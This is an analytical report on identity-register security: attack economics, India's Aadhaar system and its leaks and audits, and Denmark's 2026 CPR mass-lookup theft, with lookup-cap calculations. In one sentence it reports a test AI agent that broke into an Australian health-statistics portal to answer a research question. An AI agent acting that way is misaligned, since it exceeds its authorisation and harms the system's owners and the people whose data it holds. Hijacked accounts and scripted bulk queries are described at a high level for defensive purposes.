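Cheaper attacks expose small registers that were once not worth a thief's trouble, and a little arithmetic shows which other systems join them. A financially motivated attack pays when

s × (V − m) > c + F ÷ n

Here s is the chance of success against one target, V is the money its data would bring in, and m is the cost of turning the data into money. On the other side, c is the cost of running the attack on that target, F is the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack, and n is the number of targets that share the flaw.

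If data is worth $20,000 and costs $5,000 to sell, and an attack has an even chance of success, the expected gain is $7,500 per target. These figures and the others below are invented to show how the result changes when F and c fall.

| Target | F | n | c | Expected profit per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that one agency runs, old costs | $100,000 | 1 | $2,000 | −$94,500 |
| Software that 50 agencies run, old costs | $100,000 | 50 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
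| Software that one agency runs, new costs | $1,000 | 1 | $50 | $6,450 |
| Software that 50 agencies run, new costs | $1,000 | 50 | $50 | $7,430 |

When attacks were more expensive, unusual software protected an agency because an attacker had to recover the whole cost from a single victim. Now that attacks cost less, such an agency is almost as attractive a target as one of fifty that share the same software. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion from investigations in which AI made obscure configurations easy for attackers to understand, and warns that "everything connected to the internet is a potential target for exploitation".

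Poor staffing raises s. This hardly mattered when attacks cost far more than the data was worth, but it may now determine which of several small agencies an attacker tries first. The cost of selling the data, m, still sets a floor on the attacker's costs. If selling a dataset costs more than the dataset is worth, a thief can't profit from it, however cheap the break-in is.

Spies and stray test agents don't choose targets by expected profit. One agent broke into a portal holding Australia's unpublished health totals to answer a research question, though no criminal would have paid much for that data. A government that ranks its systems by their value to thieves would have put that portal near the bottom.

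In a federated design, even a small register therefore needs adequate defences of its own before anyone shows an interest in attacking it. The same applies to the statistics portals, test copies and half-forgotten servers around a central database. This is not a reason to merge registers, since a merger raises both V for the attacker and the blast radius.

The staffing problem is widespread. The Institute for Security Studies notes that about 45 African governments now run digital systems for public services. Even South Africa, one of the continent's leaders in AI, still lacks the state cybersecurity coordination centre its government promised a decade ago.

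The argument relies more on economics than on statistics. Nobody has shown that small state registers suffer more breaches than they did before, and the known incidents are a skewed sample because they include only those that somebody noticed. But prices have changed so much that the conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. If the new F in the table were $5,000 instead of $1,000, attacking the one-off system would still be profitable.

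### Defenders have the same tools

CERT-In calls the new models dual-use, because an organisation can find and close its own gaps with the same tools that an attacker would use to exploit them. Defenders have some advantages, since they can give an AI system their source code and internal documentation, and can search for flaws before the software goes into use. A given version of a program also contains a finite number of flaws, so each one that a maintainer repairs, as with Mozilla and the 271 Firefox flaws, leaves fewer for attackers to find.

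Defenders may also have better models than attackers. The Mainstream reports that Anthropic limited Mythos to selected companies under Project Glasswing. In the cases it investigated, Anthropic found no hacking on its Mythos-class models, and the criminals and spies used its less capable ones. This is good evidence that restricting access works to some extent, but also evidence that attackers can take 300,000 identity records without the best model.

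Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but this helps large software companies more than the agencies that cheap attacks expose. A list of 500 flaws does not help an office with one system administrator and a supplier who updates the software twice a year. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. An attacker whose AI agent fails can try elsewhere for another $50, while an agency whose agent installs a faulty fix may be unable to pay pensions. In comparing centralised and federated systems, how quickly their operators can fix flaws therefore matters as much as how well they can find them.

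Scanning code also does nothing about a password left in a public file. CERT-In found that ordinary lapses, such as exposed login details, were the underlying weakness in all the recent agent-driven incidents it had observed. This is more encouraging for defenders than the vulnerability counts, because an agency can withdraw an exposed password the same day, without waiting for anyone to write a fix. Following the AEPD's advice to hold less data and limit access to it also reduces the loss, even when an attacker has found a flaw nobody else knows about.

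## A central biometric database with many users: Aadhaar

India built Aadhaar to keep false and duplicate claimants off its welfare rolls. Before that, residents proved their identity with whatever documents they had, such as a driving licence, ration card or voter card. UIDAI issued the first Aadhaar number in September 2010. It now runs one closely guarded database, but hundreds of banks, ministries and other organisations send it queries, and many of them keep some of the answers. The publicly documented failures mostly involve these organisations and their logins, and there is no public evidence that anyone has broken into the database.

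### Enrolment and the search for duplicates

*Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), a report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, describes how people enrol in Aadhaar. An applicant goes to a centre that belongs to an enrolment agency, often a contractor for a "registrar" such as a bank or a government department. An operator records the applicant's name, date of birth, gender and address, and optionally a phone number and email address. The operator also takes ten fingerprints, scans both irises, photographs the face and scans the supporting documents. All of this goes to UIDAI's database, the Central Identities Data Repository.

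UIDAI then checks that the applicant is not already in the repository, first by comparing personal details and then by comparing fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled. Three companies supply the matching systems. If one system reports a duplicate, a second checks the result, and staff can review the case by hand before UIDAI rejects anyone. An applicant who passes receives a random 12-digit number by post. Unlike an Estonian personal code, the number does not reveal the holder's date of birth.

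The search for duplicate enrolments is the best technical argument for central storage. A computer can confirm that a woman is who she says she is by comparing her fingerprint with one record, but to confirm that she has never enrolled before, it has to compare her with everyone on file. With 1.3 billion people on file, a system that wrongly reports a match only once in a billion comparisons would still produce, on average, more than one false match for every new applicant. This is why UIDAI takes ten fingerprints and two irises rather than just a thumbprint. If each state kept its own database, it would find only the duplicates within that state, unless the states sent one another their residents' fingerprints.

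The search is good but imperfect. By November 2019 UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers, or roughly one in 2,600 of those it had issued. That count includes only the duplicates that somebody noticed. The auditors also found reports, in the Bengaluru office, of different people holding numbers with the same biometric data.

Some people never go through the full search. UIDAI does not take fingerprints from children under five, and by March 2019 it had issued about 115 million numbers to such children based on a photo, their personal details and a parent's Aadhaar. Operators could also accept poor-quality fingerprints after four failed attempts, a rule meant to avoid excluding people with worn fingers.

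### The path of an authentication request

UIDAI keeps the repository in two data centres, in Bengaluru and in Manesar, near Delhi. According to UIDAI's *About Authentication*, both handle requests all the time, so one can carry on if the other fails. At the time of the audit, a private contractor, HCL Infosystems, managed all of UIDAI's technology, so the insiders UIDAI had to trust included HCL's staff.

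The Press Information Bureau's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026) states that demographic data stays encrypted in storage and in transit. Encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk or taps a line, but it does little against an intruder with a valid login, because the system must decrypt records to show them to legitimate users.

A bank needs a licence as an Authentication User Agency (AUA), and it cannot connect to the repository directly. It sends requests through an Authentication Service Agency (ASA), a company with a secure line to UIDAI. *Implementation of Secure Authentication Technologies for Digital Financial Services*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes how a request is handled. When a customer puts a finger on the bank's reader, software on the device encrypts the data and sends it to the bank's server. The server checks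 the request, adds the bank's licence key and signature, and passes it to the ASA, which forwards it to the repository. The answer comes back the same way.

Customers can also authenticate with a one-time code that UIDAI sends to their phone or email, or with a combination of methods. A simpler check covers only the name, address or other personal details that the bank submits. UIDAI's *Requesting Entities* also describes "sub-AUAs", organisations that use Aadhaar through another organisation's licence. More organisations therefore handle Aadhaar data than hold licences.

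### Yes-or-no answers and e-KYC

Besides a yes or no, the repository can return a signed, encrypted file of the holder's personal data, which the organisation decrypts with its own key. This service is called e-KYC, short for "electronic know your customer", and is named after the identity checks that banks must carry out. Organisations need additional permission to receive this data, and those that have it are called KUAs. Under the 2019 price list, an e-KYC response cost 20 rupees and a yes or no cost half a rupee, with exemptions for government bodies and some banks.

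When a bank receives a yes, it learns that its customer's details are right but gains no new data for a thief to steal. An e-KYC file, however, gives the bank an official copy of part of the central record, and the safety of that copy depends on the bank. UIDAI has answered 24.58 billion e-KYC requests (UIDAI, *eKYC Dashboard*, 2026), or about 18 for each living holder. The number of surviving copies must be much smaller, since people deal with the same organisations repeatedly and some files no longer exist. Even so, copies of Aadhaar data now exist in many places outside the central database.

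An e-KYC request requires a biometric from the holder, such as a fingerprint, or a one-time code, so a dishonest bank employee cannot download records using only a list of Aadhaar numbers.

### How fast the system has grown

The table compares the auditors' figures with those from the e-KYC dashboard, UIDAI's *Authentication Dashboard* (2026), UIDAI's *Enrolment Dashboard* (2026) and the Press Information Bureau. Most KUAs are also AUAs, so adding the two rows would count those organisations twice.

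| | March 2021 | March–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers issued since 2010 | 1.29 billion | 1.45 billion |
| Live holders | 1.25 billion | about 1.34 billion |
| Authentications since launch | over 54 billion | 177.6 billion |
| e-KYC responses since launch | over 9 billion | 24.6 billion |
| AUAs (may request a yes or no) | 164 | 492 |
| KUAs (may request e-KYC data) | 162 | 398 |
| ASAs (forward the requests) | 22 | 35 |
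| Enrolment agencies | 436 | 965 |

In five years the number of people on file grew by less than a tenth, while the number of AUAs tripled. The most a thief could take from the repository has therefore hardly changed, but the attack surface around it is much larger. That surface also includes about 243,000 certified enrolment operators and supervisors, whose work adds new data to the repository.

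UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, gave more recent figures in September. According to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026), the system handles about 100 million authentications a day, and UIDAI is preparing for 250 to 300 million. Mishra said more than 600 organisations use Aadhaar. The difference from the dashboard may reflect growth since May or a broader definition.

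These numbers depend heavily on the law. In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar scheme but struck down the provision that let companies use authentication for their own purposes. It also cut the maximum time that authentication data may be kept from five years to six months. In 2019 Parliament restored some private use by allowing people to use Aadhaar voluntarily for bank accounts and SIM cards.

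### Logins for sale

In January 2018 Rachna Khaira, a reporter for The Tribune, a newspaper in Chandigarh, paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees (about €6.50) and received a working login within minutes. With it, she could enter an Aadhaar number on a website and see the holder's name, address, postcode, photo, phone number and email address. Software for printing Aadhaar cards cost another 300 rupees. The website did not show fingerprints or iris scans.

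The website showed a resident's record without requiring anything from that resident. UIDAI designed the search facility this way so that officials could help residents who had lost their Aadhaar or enrolment slip and might have no other way to retrieve their details. A helpdesk needs some way to do this, but the facility let anyone with the login view a record without the resident's involvement, which the e-KYC rules do not allow a bank employee to do.

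The weakness was control over accounts. The confirmation email described Khaira as an administrator for an enrolment agency, which suggests that somebody with the power to create accounts was selling them. Khaira reported that the sellers had approached village-level operators who used to enrol people for Aadhaar and had lost that work. If so, the buyers had relevant experience and a reason to want access. Khaira could not confirm whether the website belonged to the government of Rajasthan, as its address implied.

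UIDAI gave conflicting accounts. Sanjay Jindal, a senior official in its Chandigarh office, acknowledged a lapse and called it "a major national security breach". Jindal said that only two people in Punjab, the director-general and Jindal, should have had such access. In a press note the next day, UIDAI (2018) called the article "a case of misreporting", denied any breach of Aadhaar data and said that it kept a complete log of how officials used the search facility. But it acknowledged that some people had misused the facility and said that it had taken legal action against them, according to International Business Times India (2018).

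The Quint and Scroll.in's *After UIDAI's 'misreporting' charge, The Tribune says Aadhaar body has admitted* both describe how The Tribune stood by its report and treated the reference to misuse as an admission. Scroll.in wrote that the admission concerned biometric data, which goes further than the evidence. A government agency's complaint led to charges against Khaira, including impersonation and cheating. Reporters Without Borders' *Indian reporter charged after exposing trafficking in confidential data* (2018) called for the complaint to be withdrawn.

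The Tribune's main claim, that unauthorised people could buy access to residents' data, was correct, and UIDAI's own statement supports it. The scale is much less certain. Khaira wrote that more than 100,000 operators were suspected of gaining access over about six months, but gave no evidence that would let readers check that number.

### Why "1.1 billion people compromised" is too strong

International Business Times India ran a headline about over a billion Aadhaar details "reportedly sold". Aadhaar then held the data of more than 1.13 billion people, according to Global Voices' *India's biometric ID system is leaking personal data* (2018), and the login could apparently open any of their records. But nobody has shown that an intruder looked at more than a small fraction of those records, let alone copied them all.

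The time needed to view all the records depends heavily on unknown details. At one lookup per second, nonstop, a single account would need about 36 years to view 1.13 billion records. If 100,000 accounts shared the work, they would finish in little more than three hours, but they would need everyone's Aadhaar number and a system with no limit on lookups. There is no evidence that anyone organised such an effort, and village operators who wanted to print cards for paying customers had no obvious reason to.

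If UIDAI's log is as complete as UIDAI says, it could probably settle the matter by counting how many different people's records the misused accounts opened. Publishing that number would have done more for its credibility than denying the breach.

### What an unbroken repository would establish

UIDAI's denials of a breach have varied in scope. Khaira quotes a November 2017 statement that there had been "no data leak or breach at UIDAI". The press note of January 2018 denied any breach of Aadhaar data, while UIDAI's Twitter message that day denied only a breach of biometric data.

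These claims vary in strength. The narrowest, that nobody has stolen fingerprints or iris scans from the repository, fits the public evidence. The broadest, that no data has leaked from UIDAI, is hard to reconcile with its own statement that people misused the search facility. Even if nobody broke into the repository, it is reasonable to conclude that strangers read data held in it.

The narrow claim is important if true. UIDAI would have protected fingerprints, which a victim can never replace, for 16 years in one of the world's most attractive targets. But it would establish little about the security of names and addresses, and nothing about the data that banks and ministries hold.

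Even if the repository has gone 16 years without a break-in, that is limited evidence about its future risk, partly because most of those years came before AI made attacks cheap. With a 2% chance of a break-in each year, the repository would have a 72% chance of going 16 years without one. At an annual risk of 5%, that chance would be 44%, and at 10% it would be 19%. A clean record makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is consistent with a risk of either one in a thousand or one in twenty.

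All of this assumes that UIDAI would have noticed a break-in, and outsiders have little evidence on whether it would. The national auditors asked for UIDAI's files on the security of its information systems but did not get access to them. They did record that the repository had an international security certificate, ISO 27001, and that the government had declared it a "protected system". Such a certificate is evidence that an organisation manages security in an orderly way, but not that nobody has broken in.

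### Copies outside the repository

Aadhaar numbers were leaking from other places well before the Tribune case. In April 2017 the legal group SFLC India started a public list of leaks, *UIDAI / Aadhaar* (2017), because news reports of leaks had been frequent since February. The list was explicitly incomplete and relied on press reports, so it shows that outsiders saw a recurring problem but not how large the problem was. A lookup service like the one Khaira bought makes leaked numbers more dangerous, because its users can look up the name, photo and address behind each number.

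Hindustan Times' *Bank of Baroda customers' Aadhaar, account details leaked?* (2026) covers a more recent case, in which hackers were claimed in July to have obtained customers' data from the state-owned bank. The security researcher Srikanth Lakshmanan linked the alleged leak to TripleX, a criminal extortion group. By October, Hindustan Times' *From eMudhra to Bank of Baroda* (2026) was listing the bank among five major recent incidents, but this doesn't confirm what the hackers took. If the claims are right, the number of people exposed depends on how many customers the bank has. UIDAI could then truthfully say that nobody had touched its repository, even though the customers' data had been exposed.

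Biometric data may also have leaked through old fingerprint readers. Until April 2018, organisations could use readers that passed a fingerprint to other software before encrypting it, and that software might have kept a copy. UIDAI had ordered that, from June 2017, organisations use "registered devices", which encrypt the print inside the reader, but it extended the deadline several times. It also told organisations to have their software audited by the end of March 2017, but had received no audit reports by then.

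*Security of Aadhaar Information System*, a chapter of a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, examines this episode. UIDAI handled about 3.85 billion e-KYC transactions in the year before the old readers stopped working, more than 76% of all such transactions since 2013. The chapter concludes that nobody could be sure how many of these went through software capable of storing biometrics. UIDAI replied that such a large technical change took time, and that there had been no risk of this kind since April 2018.

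UIDAI's reply is reasonable about the present but does not address the earlier period. The auditors found no stored fingerprints and no victims, so this is a gap in assurance, not a known breach. It is still the most serious gap in the record, because a fingerprint copied in 2017 would still match the same person today. UIDAI could not find such copies by inspecting its own repository.

### Who checks the users

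The audit covers April 2014 to March 2019, with some statistics up to March 2021. The government tabled it in Parliament in April 2022 (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, *Audit Report on 'Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India' Presented*, 2022). It is dated, but it remains the best independent evidence of how UIDAI supervised the organisations connected to it.

The rules required every user organisation to hire a certified auditor once a year, and allowed UIDAI to do its own audits. The table shows what happened.

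| Year | User organisations | Audited by a certified auditor | Audited by UIDAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 223 | 2 (1%) | no data |
| 2016–17 | 355 | 121 (34%) | 8 |
| 2017–18 | 308 | 110 (36%) | 29 |
| 2018–19 | 204 | 106 (52%) | 8 |

In summary, the auditors wrote that no organisation had been "audited annually". This must mean that none was audited in every year, since their figures show more than a hundred audits a year from 2016 onwards. The percentage audited did rise, as UIDAI pointed out, but partly because the number of organisations shrank. Fewer were audited in 2018–19 than in 2016–17.

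The auditors also found that UIDAI did not check applicants' infrastructure and technical support before connecting them. In 2017 it ordered organisations that stored Aadhaar numbers to keep them in a separate secure store, an "Aadhaar Data Vault", but did not specify an encryption method or key strength. UIDAI described the vault as a concept rather than a specific product. It said that it monitored compliance through the audit reports that organisations submitted, but nearly half of the organisations had no such report in 2018–19.

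UIDAI accepted a recommendation to audit every connected organisation within three years. With today's 492 AUAs, that would mean about 164 audits a year, compared with a maximum of 29 in the period the auditors studied. Outside firms can do the audits, but UIDAI has to read and act on the results, and in March 2021 its headquarters and regional offices had only 243 staff in total. The auditors proposed cutting off organisations that missed their annual audit. This would be a strong incentive, but UIDAI might hesitate to cut off a ministry that pays pensions.

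### When a fingerprint does not match

A system strict enough to reject impostors' fingerprints will also reject some genuine ones. By UIDAI's figures, about 75% of fingerprint authentications succeeded in 2019–20, up from about 71% three years earlier. The failures include mistyped numbers and badly placed fingers, and many people succeed on a second attempt. But a labourer whose fingerprints have worn away will probably fail every time, so the share of people who succeed within three attempts is lower than the 98% expected if each attempt had an independent 75% chance.

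The auditors also cite a government economic survey that put failure rates at 49% in the state of Jharkhand and 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh. UIDAI said it had not analysed the reasons because it did not receive the location of each request. The lack of location data is good for residents' privacy but makes it harder to find out where people are going without food rations.

The Supreme Court ruled that nobody who deserves a benefit may lose it because authentication failed, so agencies need other ways to identify people. UIDAI has promoted iris scans and developed face recognition for this purpose, but fraudsters can try to exploit each alternative. Mishra, who called the contest with fraudsters "a cat and mouse game", told the September conference that UIDAI was adding AI-based tests to detect fake faces and fingerprints.

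### Checks without the central database

The newest part of Aadhaar is meant to reduce the number of photocopied Aadhaar cards that businesses hold. Hotels have usually identified guests by asking for a photocopy of the card, and many businesses keep such copies although the law does not permit it, according to Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026). With the app that UIDAI launched on 29 January 2026, the hotel displays a QR code listing the details it needs. The guest scans it and agrees to share a signed credential containing only those details. The hotel can also ask for a face check to confirm that the guest is the person in the credential.

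In the Government of Goa's *New Aadhaar App Dedicated to the Nation* (2026), UIDAI's chief executive, Bhuvnesh Kumar, says that the organisation checking a person's identity does not store their Aadhaar number. The app also shows holders a history of their authentications and lets them lock their biometrics, so that an impostor cannot use a copied fingerprint. Locking is useful only to people who know about it and can unlock their biometrics when they need a ration or a payment.

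An "offline" check bypasses the central repository but can still involve UIDAI. UIDAI's *Offline Verification Seeking Entity (OVSE)* (2026) requires each organisation to supply a web address to which UIDAI will send the response. For checks that work this way, UIDAI's servers take part and could record which organisation received a response and when. A printed QR code with UIDAI's signature is closer to the ordinary meaning of offline, because the organisation can check the signature by itself.

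Organisations may also store the credentials they receive if the holder explicitly consents, so a hotel could still build a database of guests. A thief who broke into it would probably find fewer fields than in a drawer of photocopies, but the signature would guarantee their accuracy. How much better this is than photocopies depends on whether hotels request only a name and photo, or every available field because guests rarely refuse.

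Take-up is growing from a low base. About 100 organisations had registered by April 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *100 Entities Onboard to use Aadhaar-Based Offline Verification* (2026), and 300 by early November. By September people had downloaded the app nearly 60 million times, a number equal to about 4% of live holders. The app may reach more people than that because one phone can hold profiles for five family members, although some downloads will be repeats or unused.

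The app does not shrink the repository, because UIDAI still needs everyone's biometrics to search for duplicates. It has not reduced online traffic so far either. Many of its users are hotels, event organisers and employers that would otherwise have asked for a card, and UIDAI expects online authentications to more than double. Business Standard's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026) reports that UIDAI's ten-year plan also includes possible authentication outside India, which would add points of entry. The plan provides for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, because Mishra expects today's methods to become vulnerable within three to five years. Stronger encryption would not have stopped the sellers in the Tribune case, because they offered working logins.

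The app creates a new risk by letting holders change their registered phone number, which previously required a visit to a service centre. UIDAI sends one-time codes to that number, so an impostor who changed it could receive the codes and authenticate as the victim. The identity check for changing the number therefore has to be at least as strong as the fingerprint check that the codes can replace.

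## Bulk lookups through authorised accounts: Denmark's population register

In September 2026 an intruder used one small company's access to Denmark's population register, the CPR, to collect data on about 8.8 million people, more than the country's whole population. The figure comes from Danish officials, and nobody has published an equivalent for the logins sold in India. The company had an authorised account, a legitimate connection through which an outside organisation queries a register, and the register returned data to whoever used that account. The intruder did not break into the CPR system itself, according to the ministry's account in IntelFusions' *Hijacked supplier access exposes 8.8 million Danish IDs* (2026).

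### Ten days in September

The theft became public on Monday 5 October. The official announcement, Det Centrale Personregister's *Omfattende uautoriseret adgang til borgeres CPR-oplysninger* (2026), reports that someone obtained names, addresses, CPR numbers and other data by misusing a Danish company's right to search the register.

*‘A deeply serious incident’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the register has about 11 million records because it keeps people who have died or moved abroad. The intruder got about four in five of these records, or roughly 8.8 million. Denmark has some 6 million residents, so roughly 5 million records belong to people who have died or left. Even if the intruder took all of those, at least 3.8 million or so current residents must also be affected.

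The broadcaster TV 2 obtained the CPR office's report of the incident to the Danish data protection agency. According to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026), an article in a Danish tabloid, the intruder had access for 21 days and 17 hours, from 10 September to 2 October. The office's preliminary findings suggest that the lookups stopped on 20 September. If so, the intruder stopped voluntarily after ten days, and the account stayed open for another twelve.

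Officials told a press briefing on 6 October that the account had made well over 14 million lookups in those ten days, and that 8.8 million of them had returned a record. They had found the theft through an invoice. Companies pay for each lookup, and on the evening of Friday 2 October this small company's bill came to what Mikkel Leihardt, a department head at the ministry, called "a very large amount". B.T.'s *CPR-læk blev opdaget på grund af dyr faktura* (2026) gives the same account of the briefing.

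A fee per lookup discourages a company from making needless ones, but it did not deter an intruder whose lookups were billed to someone else. The state must have been counting the lookups to charge for them, yet nobody used the count to trigger an alert. Christina Egelund, the minister for research, education and digitalisation, agreed that there should have been a warning. In B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026), Egelund concedes that the safeguards around this kind of access were not solid enough.

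The limit on which data fields private companies can see seems to have held, but nothing effective limited the number of people whose records could be looked up. According to IntelFusions, the ministry says the intruder saw only the data open to private companies. The register also records family relationships, citizenship, guardianship and membership of the national church, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Minister efter orientering* (2026). Officials named none of these among the stolen data, although their list ended with "etc."

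Danes can also ask the register to protect their name and address. The intruder did not get those details for people who had done so, but the official wording does not make clear whether the intruder got their CPR numbers.

### Confirmed facts and reported claims

Officials at first declined to name the company. On 9 October, Pays ApS, an IT firm in Odense, confirmed that it was the company, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026), a second article with a similar headline. The CPR office told the data protection agency that everything pointed to a compromise of the company's IT systems. More specific accounts of how the intruder got in come from the press or from an anonymous source.

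That source contacted the newspaper Politiken and claimed to be the hacker. According to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *New data leak in Denmark hits 11,000 people* (2026), the person said they had used the login of a former employee whose password was "123456". They said there was no second check, such as a code sent to a phone, and put the number of queries at 14,919,352. They also denied any plan to sell the data and claimed not to know what anyone could do with it.

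The person gave Politiken a file of just under 8.8 million CPR numbers, according to B.T.'s *Afslører* (2026). The file is good evidence that they had the stolen data, but it does not show how they got it. The query count fits the official figure of well over 14 million, but it is weaker evidence because officials had announced that figure two days before Politiken published the claim, so an impostor could have matched it.

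The password claim has some independent support. Politiken reviewed the leaked login details that the hacker supposedly used and found that at least three of Pays's profiles, including the administrator account, had the password "123456". This does not establish which login the intruder used.

The claim that AI was involved also comes from a press report, not an official finding. Computerworld's *AI byggede programmet bag gigantisk CPR-læk* (2026) reports that AI built the program behind the theft and that the job apparently did not take a highly specialised hacker. That is easy to believe, since a program that repeats one kind of query is simple to write. A competent programmer could probably have written it without AI, so AI's main effect in a case like this is to let less skilled people write such programs.

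Some details are disputed, but the security lesson is the same however the intruder got hold of the account. The account could make 14 million lookups, and nobody noticed for three weeks.

### How many people one account can expose

The blast radius of a hijacked account has two limits, and the smaller one applies:

people exposed = the smaller of R and r × t × h

R is the number of people whose records the account can reach. r is the rate of lookups, and t is the time until somebody detects and stops them or the intruder chooses to stop. h is the share of lookups that return the record of someone the intruder has not yet seen.

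In the Danish case, the intruder made 14 million lookups in ten days, or about 16 a second. Of these, 8.8 million (63%) were hits, so the account exposed about ten new people every second. R was at most 11 million, the size of the register, and probably somewhat less because of the protected names and addresses. At the same rate, the intruder would have reached 11 million in twelve and a half days. In practice h would fall as the intruder ran out of new people, so the last records would take longer.

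A lookup limit is a cap or alarm on how many records one account may query in a given time, and it reduces r or t. The table applies a cap of 1,000 lookups a day and some variations, with h fixed at 63%. The last row uses the number of companies with access to the register, which was 1,039 in October according to B.T.'s *1039 virksomheder har fået indskærpet sikkerhed efter CPR-læk* (2026).

| Case | Lookups a day | Duration | People exposed |
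|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026, as it happened | 1.4 million | 10 days | 8.8 million |
| Same rate until the invoice | 1.4 million | 21.7 days | up to 11 million (the whole register) |
| Same rate, alarm after ten minutes | 1.4 million | 10 minutes | 6,100 |
| Cap of 1,000 a day | 1,000 | 10 days | 6,300 |
| Cap of 1,000 a day, until the invoice | 1,000 | 21.7 days | 13,700 |
| Cap of 1,000 a day, unnoticed for a year | 1,000 | 365 days | 230,000 |
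| Cap of 1,000 a day, all 1,039 companies hijacked | 1.04 million | 10 days | 6.5 million |

The cap would have reduced the number of people exposed by ten days of lookups by a factor of about 1,400. With it in place, the intruder would have needed 38 years to make 14 million lookups. Even without a cap, an alarm that cut off the account after ten minutes would have limited exposure about as well.

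A cap without an alarm makes theft harder to notice. Officials caught the September theft because the bill was absurdly high, but they might have mistaken a bill for 10,000 lookups for that of a busy month. The cap reduces r but allows t to grow, and the intruder could still collect data on 230,000 people within a year.

A cap on each account also does little against someone who controls many accounts. The last row is an extreme case, but cheap AI agents have made it more plausible. A register therefore needs an alarm on its total traffic as well as on each account.

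A single cap wouldn't suit everyone, because a thousand lookups a day may be plenty for a local club but far too few for a bank that wants to update a million addresses. The register could instead base each company's cap on its normal use and allow larger jobs by appointment. Fourteen million lookups by a small firm would have exceeded almost any cap set this way.

The formula applies equally to a federated system. If one of the 171 organisations that query Estonia's population register had an account with no effective limit on lookups, someone who hijacked it could do what the intruder did in Denmark.

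### A legal condition without a technical check

Danish law already limited R, at least on paper. According to Constantin's summary of the ministry's access terms, section 38 of the Civil Registration System Act gives private companies access only to data on a specified group of people whom they have identified individually in advance. A company may check its customers' addresses, for example, but may not browse the register.

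If the software had enforced that condition, a thief who hijacked the account of a company with 20,000 listed customers could have taken at most 20,000 records, however fast the lookups ran.

The software evidently did not compare each lookup with such a list, since the register returned data on 8.8 million people. The CPR office noted that the lookups far exceeded the company's customer base. Officials have given no technical explanation for the missing check, and Egelund limited what she would disclose because of the police investigation. The most likely explanation is that the state relied on the company's promise to look up only its own customers, which could not stop an intruder using the company's account.

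A strict check would have been awkward to run because companies gain and lose customers every day. They would have to keep updating their customer lists, and a new customer might have to wait for service until the register had the new list. The check would have been especially hard to apply to Pays, which IntelFusions, citing Malwarebytes' summary of Danish reporting, describes as selling address updates. The people Pays had reason to look up probably changed with each client.

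The lists would also be sensitive, because trade unions, law firms and insurers are among the organisations with access. If the state stored all their lists beside the population register, it would know who belonged to which union and who had hired which lawyer, and so would anyone who broke in. A breach of the central database would therefore do more damage, even though the check is meant to limit the damage from misuse of a single account.

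The state could get much of the benefit by asking each company only how many customers it has. If a company with 20,000 customers looked up a 20,001st person, the register could pause its account until someone had reviewed it. A thief could still look up 20,000 strangers, but the loss would stay in proportion to the company's size, and the company would not have to reveal any customer's name.

### The November incident

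After the September theft, the ministry began technical monitoring of lookups. On 23 November, the ministry discovered that someone had again gained unauthorised access, this time to data on 11,000 people. The monitoring stopped the incident, according to the ministry's statement in Jyllands-Posten's *Endnu et CPR-læk med 11.000 personer er blevet opdaget* (2026). People with protected names and addresses were again not affected.

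The next day, police charged an 18-year-old man, who has not been convicted. They searched his parents' home in a small town south of Aarhus and seized computers and a phone, according to B.T.'s *Teenager er sigtet efter læk af 11.000 CPR-numre* (2026).

In a rough before-and-after comparison, the second incident exposed 800 times fewer people than the first. At September's speed, an intruder would have collected 11,000 records in about 18 minutes, which is what one would expect from an alarm that works within minutes, though the alarm took longer if the lookups were slower.

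This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the monitoring, because other things may have changed too. The second intruder may have been a different person with different aims, had a slower program or never wanted the whole register. The ministry had also reminded companies of the security rules in October, and some had probably changed their passwords after reading the news. The 11,000 lookups are known because the monitoring caught them, so any theft slow enough to escape it would be missing from the comparison.

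The ministry also has an interest in showing that its new system works. Even so, the monitoring probably deserves most of the credit. The only other safeguard known to have caught such lookups was the invoice, and the next one might have been a week or more away. At September's speed, a week of lookups would expose about 6 million people.

### Misuse too slow for an alarm

A limit on volume would miss cases like one in Copenhagen, where an employee in the city's marriage office made 1,745 unjustified CPR lookups between June 2023 and July 2024 and passed on data about 70 people for payment. The city learned of this only when the police's National Unit for Special Crime contacted it, according to *Orientering om CPR-sag* (2026), a briefing from Københavns Kommune to its councillors.

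That is four or five lookups a day, so a cap of 1,000 would not have stopped them. An alarm for unusual speed would not have gone off either, because an office worker may well look up more people than that for good reasons. Comparing the lookups with the office's marriage cases might have caught the employee, since most of the people looked up presumably had no wedding planned. But this would require the office to log a reason for each lookup and somebody to connect the two sets of records.

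The case matters despite the small number of victims. Somebody paid for information about 70 particular people and presumably had a use for it. Each of them may be harmed much more than an average person among the 8.8 million, whose data may sit unused in a file.

The employee was authorised to log in. The Indian sellers dealt in working logins, and the Russian group in North Africa started with stolen ones. None of these thefts is known to have begun with a flaw in the register's own software, so a government could fix every such flaw and still be exposed to thefts like these.

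### The review and the planned modernisation

On 5 October Egelund ordered a security review of the whole CPR system, with no deadline. Three days later she said she hoped to have something more concrete to announce "within a very short time". The review was meant to find out whether the system could be made more secure before the government decided on any larger redesign, according to B.T.'s *Digitaliseringsminister varsler snart nyt om CPR-systemets fremtid* (2026).

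The ministry wrote to all 1,039 companies with access on 9 October. It reminded them that they must have someone responsible for security and must regularly check which employees can see CPR data, B.T. reports. Reminders are worth sending, but they cannot make so many companies safe. If each company had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of its account in any year, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one did. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be practically certain. The register's designers therefore have to assume that somebody is misusing one of its accounts.

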